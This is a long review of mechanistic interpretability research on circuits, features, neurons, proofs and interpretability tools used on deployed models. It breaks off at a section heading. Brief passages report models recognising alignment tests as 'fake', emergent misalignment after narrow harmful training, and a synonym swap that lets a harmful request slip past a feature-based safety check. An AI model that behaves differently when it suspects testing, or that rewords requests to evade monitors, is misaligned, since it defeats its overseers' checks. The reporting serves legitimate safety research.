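Most circuit research studies a finished model, but developers keep training their models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits for four simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. It follows these circuits through all 300 billion tokens of training, during which Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model.

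Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday" or "11" into "12", lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

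To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, they divided the indirect object circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and the final heads use it to raise the right name or lower the wrong one. At each saved copy of the model, they identified the heads that currently had each role and calculated:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads with that role / effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step

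Once the circuit had formed, these figures were stable and did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed function. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final heads. The results were similar in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The method makes this stability somewhat easier to find. Tigges and colleagues selected the heads anew each time by testing for the expected role, and counted any head that scored at least 10% on that test. Even when these heads account for 50% of the effect, other components could account for much of the rest. But the procedure did not guarantee that heads with these roles would account for so much of the effect at every stage, or in models of such different sizes.

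One difference was that the circuit in Pythia 160M had no duplicate token heads, while those in the larger models did. More surprisingly, a type of head that hurts performance in GPT-2 small helps in Pythia. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier components have made likely. In GPT-2 small they mostly lower the right name, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. In Pythia both names are likely by that point, and the heads lower the wrong one, which appears twice. A law that these heads reduce accuracy would therefore fail in Pythia, but a law that they suppress repeated, already likely words would cover both models.

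All of the Pythia models share a design and a training dataset, so this is mainly a test of size and training time, not of different ways to train a model. There is less direct evidence about random starting weights. The small transformers with the two cues came from ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. Seven of the ten learned both rules, and six of those seven passed the ablation test for separate routes, so separate routes were common but not universal even with the same data and design. In all six, the copying circuit was larger than the circuit for the memorised table, with 73 to 91 connections compared with 29 to 47.

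### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best candidate for a regularity shared by many language models. They continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If "Ilse Varga" appears in a text and "Ilse" appears again later, an induction head raises the score of "Varga" as the next word, even if that name was not in the training data.

The usual mechanism takes two heads in different layers. Assuming that each name is a single token, it works like this:

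1. At "Varga", a previous token head copies in information about the token just before it. The vector at that position now also records that "Ilse" came before.
2. At the second "Ilse", the induction head searches for an earlier position that records "Ilse" as the token before it. It finds "Varga" and copies that token's identity to the output.

The second head depends on the first head's output, so the mechanism needs at least two layers of attention. Because the rule does not involve the tokens' meanings, it also works on random sequences.

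Olsson and others found in 2022 that induction heads appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of all the sizes they studied. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models, so a forty-fold difference in model size had little effect on when they formed. The ability to complete year ranges correctly, which relies partly on induction heads, appeared immediately after the heads did.

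The circuits for copying random words provide a further test because the researchers weren't searching for induction heads. In every Pythia model with more than 70 million weights, heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were heavily concentrated among the connections that all conditions shared. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 such heads were in this shared core. Their weights also fit the two-step account, since they were better suited to reading the output of previous token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers. So the heads central to copying recur even in circuits that share few connections.

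The regularity depends partly on word frequency, which the mechanism does not account for. Pythia 70M copied only 30% of words from the rarest band and 67% from the most common. The larger models got at least 93% right in every band, though all five settled on the answer in later layers when the words were rare. When the target came before the repeated words instead of after them, accuracy was zero. This is expected if the mechanism copies the token *after* a match, although a model without any induction heads might fail in the same way.

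The law is arguably true in part by definition, because any transformer that can continue a random repeated sequence has to move information from the earlier occurrence, and researchers will call whichever heads do this induction heads. But the definition doesn't imply when these heads form, that they work in two steps, or that a small group of them does most of the copying. These are empirical claims, and they have held up in several models. The evidence is much stronger for copying than for broader claims that induction heads explain how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions later work that found models producing similar-looking repetition through different internal computations, so repetition in a model's output doesn't by itself show that induction heads caused it.

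### Features that change with the dictionary

Attention heads are fixed parts of a model's design, but researchers have to extract features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and decide in advance how many to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the features depend on that number. It compares eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

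One method moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature helps the smaller autoencoder reproduce the model's activations, the feature carries information that was missing. If adding it makes the reproduction worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and the feature duplicates it. Both results were common. In GPT-2 small, features whose direction had a similarity below about 0.7 to every feature in the smaller autoencoder tended to be new, and the rest tended to be duplicates. The new features are evidence that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

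Larger autoencoders have a different problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one. Training rewards descriptions that use few features, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features contain the same information.

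Leask and colleagues found signs that some features in real autoencoders combine simpler ones. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it decomposed a feature for "Einstein", for instance, into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. These components often resembled features from smaller autoencoders.

For causal laws, the difficulty is mainly in deciding which features the laws should refer to. Suppose adding the "blue" direction to a model's activations makes it talk about blue things. Training another autoencoder doesn't change that, because the intervention acts on the model and the autoencoder only suggested the direction. But a researcher with the larger autoencoder may never find "blue" and may instead report three narrower laws about blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. The method does not determine which of these features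 are the network's real parts. The stitching experiments measure how well features reproduce activations, so they don't show how much the effects of interventions differ between autoencoder sizes.

Leask and colleagues aren't sure that a single correct list of features exists. They recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for practical work, but it makes the claim "the model has a feature for X" incomplete unless it specifies the autoencoder.

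### Which descriptions carry over

Descriptions of function replicate better than lists of parts. Single connections replicate worst, since many disappear when a researcher draws new prompts. Whole circuits replicate better in function than in composition. Attention heads fall between connections and whole circuits. They can be quite stable within one finished model, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two different tasks shared about 78% of their heads. But heads can swap roles as training continues. The roles, and the order in which they act, have held up across training and a range of model sizes, though mostly on simple tasks and within one family of models.

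A component can keep the same role across prompts while its internal signals change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes other work in which the same name mover head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates while still copying a name. Someone who knows only the head's role could predict its output on a new template, but an intervention on its internal signal that works on one template might not work on another.

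There is a trade-off here between generality and specificity, as there is between the broader account of modular addition and the clock and pizza formulas. The claim that models of this kind have name movers applies to many networks but doesn't specify which head to ablate. The claim that head 6 in layer 4 is a name mover does, but in Pythia 160M it stopped being true about a tenth of the way through training. Anyone who wants to use the general law to control a particular model has to find the relevant heads in that model first, and look for them again after retraining it.

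Wu and colleagues suggest handling the limits on prompts similarly, by defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A law about the circuit would then hold for the whole task by definition. But to apply the law to a new prompt, a researcher would need to know beforehand which circuit the prompt will use, and Wu and colleagues say there is not yet a principled way to tell.

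## Predictions and proofs about untested inputs

A researcher who already knows what an intervention did can usually find an account of the network that fits the result, because there are many components, alignment maps and scoring methods to try. Predicting the result in advance removes most of that freedom. For example, the flexible maps that matched a random language model to an algorithm failed on new names. This is why Geiger and colleagues want computational explanations to extend to unseen cases.

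A correct prediction is weak evidence for a causal account if simpler methods would have made it too. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, always predicting a correct answer will be right 95% of the time and requires no knowledge of the network. The model's confidence predicts its accuracy better. A classifier trained on the model's activations may do better still, even if it relies on information that the model never uses. A causal account should predict better than all of these, especially on inputs unlike the ones that researchers used to develop it. Correlations can fail when conditions change, as when a barometer that predicts storms well falls because someone carries it up a mountain.

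### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made this comparison with Llama 3 8B Instruct, trying to predict whether its answers to new prompts were right. For each of five tasks, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find its variables in the model. They ran the search only on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. Then they changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same.

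| Task | What the model has to do | Variable | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Give the name that appears only once | Whether that is the first or second name | Chinese names; a rephrased question |
| Price range | Say whether a price is between two limits | How the price compares with the limits | Another currency symbol; typos |
| Countries | Complete an entry with a city's country | The country | Another language; examples from a single country |
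| Exam questions | Choose one of four options | Position of the chosen option | New labels for the options; a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A" |
| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction not to identify passages from the books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased question |

These changes lowered the model's accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed the variable in its usual way. For an indirect object prompt, it works like this:

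1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer. Suppose it gives the first name.
2. Copy the activations that carry the variable into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the patched model gives the first name in those prompts too.

If it does so in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the new prompt is probably right. A low score suggests the model reached its answer some other way. The method works without examples of wrong answers but needs many extra runs.

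The second method, value probing, takes less computation. It trains a simple classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the activations for a city fall between those typical of France and those typical of Spain, the confidence is low and the method predicts an error.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the probability the model gave its own answer, and with classifiers trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers. The test sets contained as many right answers as wrong ones. The scores in the table below are the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Where a method had several versions, it shows the best one for each row.

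| Prompts | Model's confidence | Classifier at the last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price range, familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Another currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Countries, familiar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
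| Examples from a single country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary classifier beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, but the classifier was much less reliable once the prompts changed. When the currency symbol changed, for example, the classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

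Changing the method and the activations at the same time makes it hard to tell which one helped. A narrower comparison uses the same kind of classifier on two sets of activations, those that carry the causal variable and those that don't. The classifier predicted better with the causal variable for seven of the ten changes. With Chinese names, it scored 0.81 with the variable and 0.54 without it. The scores were almost equal for two others, and for rephrased indirect object questions the classifier did better without the causal variable, at 0.75 against 0.67. Causal variables seem to carry over to changed inputs better than other activations, but not always. Part of the success of counterfactual simulation probably comes from the patching itself.

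### Where the predictions failed

Counterfactual simulation did worst on exam questions. On familiar ones, it was slightly less accurate than the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to knowing little about the mechanism. Questions on law and abstract algebra share little besides their multiple-choice format, so the only variable the researchers could use was the position of the chosen option. A model can select an option in its usual way even after getting the algebra wrong.

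The method also depends on a rule for extracting the answer, because in the price task the model writes a long response before or after its "yes" or "no". Counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 with such a rule. A version that instead compared the first words of the responses scored only 0.62 when the currency symbol changed.

Some of the near-perfect scores on the indirect-object task may be too high. Huang and colleagues allow the expected value of the variable to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. In this task, taking it from the prompt amounts to using the correct answer, which the other methods don't have.

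They also found that variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, but some activations in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted errors poorly on changed prompts. They think this is probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Researchers can therefore use an intervention to establish that a variable matters and still not know which variable will go wrong in a new situation.

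A detector with a good score may also be less useful in practice than it looks, because real errors are often rare. Suppose a model gets 4 answers in 100 wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. In every 100 answers, it will flag about 3 wrong ones and 19 right ones.

These predictions are also limited, because they require running the model on the new prompt and reading its activations. A full causal law would let someone predict the model's behaviour from the prompt alone. Wang and colleagues came closer to this when they used the indirect object circuit to design prompts that would confuse GPT-2 small.

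Forecasting the effects of further training would be harder still. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes that how far the harmful behaviour spreads depends on how much the model's activations for the training prompts overlap with those for the other questions before this training begins. If so, one could measure the overlap and predict the spread before training the model. A fair test would also check whether similarity in wording predicts the spread equally well.

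### Predicting when a neuron fires

Goodfire has tried to make predictions about much smaller parts of a model. Cammarata, who wrote the essay behind the "Scar" and "Simba" demonstration, argues that individual neurons are already meaningful units and that researchers don't need sparse autoencoders to decompose them. A neuron can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles seemed to have one main function, about 7% seemed to have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

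That is a large change from 2023, when a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models, but acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The essay presents the claim as a working hypothesis.

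*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways.

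In the first test, detection, a language model read a description of the neuron and a passage of text, then predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

The second was simulation, in which the predictions covered each token and the strength of the neuron's activation. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, so the researchers measured how much of that damage the simulated activations could repair:

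recovery = damage repaired by simulated activations / most damage that could be repaired

Suppose removing a neuron raises the model's error by 10 units, and at most 8 of them can be repaired. A simulation that repairs 4 of those 8 scores 50%. The reported score was 73%, for the range in which neurons are strongly active.

In the third test, the researchers used descriptions of neurons to write new text that would activate them. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive of the three results because the researchers successfully predicted the effect of inputs they had not observed. Still, text that fits a description can strongly activate a neuron even if the description omits other things that activate the neuron.

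The 95% figure is harder to interpret. Random text is an easy comparison, because hardly any of it is about the *Titanic*. Someone who described the *Titanic* neuron as responding to "ships" would do well on this test but badly if the other passages were about other ships. The research group EleutherAI describes a similar problem with simulation scores based on correlation. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high score.

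The 95% score compares text that activates a neuron with random text, so it doesn't by itself show that neurons are easier to describe than other directions. A good baseline would describe and score random directions in the same way. Tigges and colleagues did use random directions as a baseline when they analysed neurons' roles. Heap and colleagues showed why such a baseline matters when they found that features from random transformers got description scores much like those from trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on all the standard measures.

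Other groups have found further reasons to study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

### From neurons to behaviour

Knowing when a neuron fires may reveal little about how it affects the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

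Predicting behaviour also means combining many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts while raising the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Writing an accurate sentence about each of those 286,000 neurons would not by itself give a short explanation of why the model chose its next word.

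*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes, as a baseline, that any such account should predict the model's behaviour better than a person can by reading the prompt. This standard is hard to meet on ordinary text, because anyone who reads a question about the *Titanic* can guess that the model will write about a ship. The essay therefore suggests testing on prompts where a reader's guesses are less reliable, such as nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and random patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt.

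Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their function generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. The neurons need no labelled data, but classifiers trained on labelled examples, which rely on plain correlation, usually did better.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

A proof can cover all new inputs, while prediction tests can cover only a sample of them. Running a model on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but this is infeasible for a language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes a shorter proof possible.

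Researchers trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so a 12 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as a 10. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

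To turn this account into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number from the model's weights. They prove that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. If the program gives 95%, the model gets at least 95% of all inputs right. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program needs.

One shortcut relies on attention averaging information. Suppose the input is 10, 40, 25, 7, where the largest number is 40 and the last is 7. Simpler inputs keep 40 as the largest number and 7 as the last, but fill the remaining places with only one other number from the list, such as 40, 10, 10, 7 or 40, 25, 25, 7. If the model gives 40 for every such input, it must also give 40 for the original. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It saves more work by assuming the worst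 possible order.

Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, the attention that a number receives depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so the program can group many inputs and check only a worst case for each group.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
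| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also group inputs, using the attention pattern | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Same, without a better way of adding worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less arithmetic than the first, and the performance it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs about 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but it guarantees much lower performance than the model actually achieves.

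The last two rows differ in how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to the margin and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But if the program finds the lowest value of each part separately, it gets 0 and −10, which add up to a worst-case margin of −10. That would require y to be 0 and 10 at the same time. If the researcher knows that the second part depends mainly on y, the program can avoid this error by adding that part's average for each value of y to the first part before looking for the worst case.

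A proof of this kind resembles an ablation in which the researcher replaces everything unexplained with the values that would reduce the model's performance most. This is a much stricter test than using zeros or averages. It also gives a way to compare explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a method for assessing any mechanistic explanation by its accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their own models, where proofs of the same type tended to give a better guarantee when one simple pattern accounted for more of a model's attention.

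These results are about as close as the field has come to a causal law with a fully stated range. The theorem covers every input and every network of this design, so researchers who retrain a model must run the program again but don't need a new theorem. Gross and colleagues also applied their approach to 604 more models, trained on lists of other lengths. However, the task is tiny, and the guarantee concerns only accuracy on it.

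### Why small errors add up

The short proofs give weak guarantees because the explanation leaves out part of the network. Gross and colleagues describe the attention pattern as one main component plus a remainder that looks like noise. The main component is about 620 times larger than the next one, so the remainder has little effect on what the model does, but a proof still has to allow for it.

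The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified the final product, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. In the real network, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the only way the researchers found to establish this was to multiply out the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

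Adding more layers can make the problem much worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a bound of this form:

possible error after a layer = K × possible error before it + new error from that layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the error can reach 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The true error may stay close to 0.01, but we can't assume this in the proof.

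Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow of why noise doesn't build up. If so, a network might be quite predictable in practice and still have no compact proof of its behaviour. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would be less certain than proofs but might give a number other than zero.

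*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each task. It starts from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but describes many layers of a model with a single list of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. The guarantee was vacuous (too weak to rule anything out) for the whole model and informative only within a single MLP layer.

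Much of the error in the MLPs came from several features acting on the same neuron. On average, the largest feature made up only 30% of the total feature activity at a neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the model performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the crosscoder considerably less accurate. Training can therefore produce explanations that are easier to use in a proof, but in this case the full proof still fails.

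### Guarantees for small regions

Another line of work proves guarantees that cover all small changes to the vectors of a particular input, rather than every possible input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this approach to find circuits in image models. They run the full network and the circuit on the same input, and use verification software to prove that their outputs stay close under all of these changes. They can also prove that the circuit still works when the activations outside it take any value that inputs in a chosen region could produce, so the result doesn't rely on a single type of ablation. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail after even tiny changes to the input.

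In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models. They examined two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that the original indirect object study had classed as duplicate token heads. On 60 prompts, they checked whether they could prove that each head's attention would stay on the same token under small changes.

| Size of change | Head 10 | Head 1 |
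|---|---|---|
| None (share with the expected attention) | 100% | 60% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |

At a change of 0.002, neither head passed. Head 1 had the expected attention on only 36 of the 60 prompts to begin with, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that single inputs could not have revealed the difference between the heads. The test does show that much of head 1's apparent success was fragile.

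The regions are also extremely small. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another. A region can therefore contain infinitely many vectors but no other sentence. For a small BERT model, they also built regions containing five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what someone using a language model would care about. With these larger regions, they found differences between two heads that they had missed with the small ones.

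The method becomes less precise in larger models. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, it certified 41.1% of cases as stable, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. The true share of stable cases could be anywhere between those figures. Each case took about 2,700 seconds. Beyond the first layer, the calculations also use an error estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, so the certificates are less secure than a proof from the weights alone.

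Explanations built from sparse autoencoders may change even with ordinary rewording of the input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence's main features described cultivating a pathogen. After one word was replaced with a synonym, the main features described workplace culture instead. A safety check that relied on those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

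They measured how much the 20 most active features changed in five model families when prompts were reworded. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word reduced the overlap in the worst layer to 0.27, meaning roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same. Having another model rephrase the sentence reduced it to 0.05, or about 2 of the 20. Other models did better, but none kept an overlap above 0.38 in its worst layer after rephrasing. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token for 21% of the prompts.

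Ladner and Althoff then trained the autoencoder to stay close to GPT-2 throughout a region of possible rewordings. This cut the upper bound they could prove on its error by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to remain. Their verification software can't yet track a region through a whole language model, so they built a separate region at each layer from the activations of reworded prompts. The guarantees therefore cover the autoencoder at a single layer, not the whole path from a prompt's wording to the model's answer.

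## Interpretability used on deployed AI models

No proof or certificate yet covers a model as large as those in everyday use, but developers still have to make decisions about such models. Some have therefore applied interpretability tools to them without any guarantee that the tools are right. The results are detailed descriptions of a few cases, like case reports in medicine. Most of these results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models.

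The conclusions a case report can support depend on whether the researchers changed something inside the model, changed only its input text, or just read its activations.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features inside a model affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method. Because a model's MLPs are hard to interpret, researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for them. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLPs will add to the residual stream. The model with its MLPs replaced by the transcoder is called the replacement model.

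Making a graph takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its heads attend.
2. Run the replacement model with attention fixed in the same proportions, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the weak contributions and group features with similar meanings.

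With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up:

contribution of feature A to feature B = A's activation × strength of the connection from A to B on this prompt

The corrections ensure that the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the graph is correct. Without corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

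*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features that favour naming a capital together raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

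The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". This is better evidence than a change from "Scar" to "Simba", because a damaged model might well answer "Simba" but would be unlikely to name the capital of whichever state the researchers chose. The result shows that the model can use the Texas features to find a capital, but not how much of the original answer came through them rather than through the direct route. The researchers also had to add features more strongly when the new place wasn't a US state, which suggests that the regularity has a limited range.

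The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and that the published examples are a biased selection. The corrections in a graph stand for computation that nobody has explained, and a graph for one prompt may not apply to the next. Because the method fixes the attention, a graph also can't explain why a head attends where it does. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend, which a graph of this kind would miss.

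### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a simpler tool that needs no stand-in network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one position would change the final vectors at that position and every later one. They average the results over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

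lens matrix = average of (change in a final vector / small change in this layer's vector)

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final scoring step. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Older readouts, such as the one that ranked "Paris" first at layer 23, skip the matrix, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The lens matrix corrects for changes in coordinates between layers.

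A J-lens reading is therefore based on causal effects, unlike the output of an ordinary classifier trained on activations. But these are the average effects of tiny changes on other prompts. An activation could have a very different effect on the current prompt, just as attribution patching can mispredict the result of a real patch.

Some of the paper's most striking examples are readings of the model's activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it just counted to five. As it did so, the lens displayed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the words concerned a bug in some code, the function of a protein given only as a raw sequence, or suspicious search results containing hidden instructions. These readings show that such information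 is available in the activations.

The researchers intervened in several ways to test whether the model uses what they read from its activations. In one, they swapped two words' coordinates. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 for "Texas" and 1 for "California", they can change these to 1 and 5 without changing anything at right angles to the two directions. If the model then reasons about California, it uses what they read.

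They also suppressed the whole set of activations that the lens can express. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning it had to do internally. The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. However, the set depends partly on how many words the researchers allow at a time. They keep this number small because the vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of enough word directions could describe almost any activation. They acknowledge that the number is somewhat arbitrary.

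Two experiments bear more directly on safety. In the first, the lens displayed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some alignment tests, and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. In the second, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They predicted that this would also improve its behaviour when nobody interrupted, and it did. Removing the representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" then undid most of the improvement. The successful prediction is good evidence that what a model is disposed to say is linked to how it acts. The effect of the removal is harder to interpret, because removing "honest" might also make a model without this training behave worse.

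The lens's readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and each of its directions corresponds to a single token, although many concepts need several. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute part of the noise to the averaging, because the slopes at some positions are very erratic. For example, suppose a direction raises the score of "Texas" by 1 at 99 positions and lowers it by 201 at one. The average is −1.02, so the lens would show the direction as lowering the score, although it raises the score at 99 of the 100 positions.

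Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The lens also calculates slopes differently, using a method from another variant called the R-lens, and filters out words that appear spuriously. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present this work as preliminary. The list of words for one activation can change when the lens improves, even though the model hasn't changed.

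### What investigators learned from four break-ins

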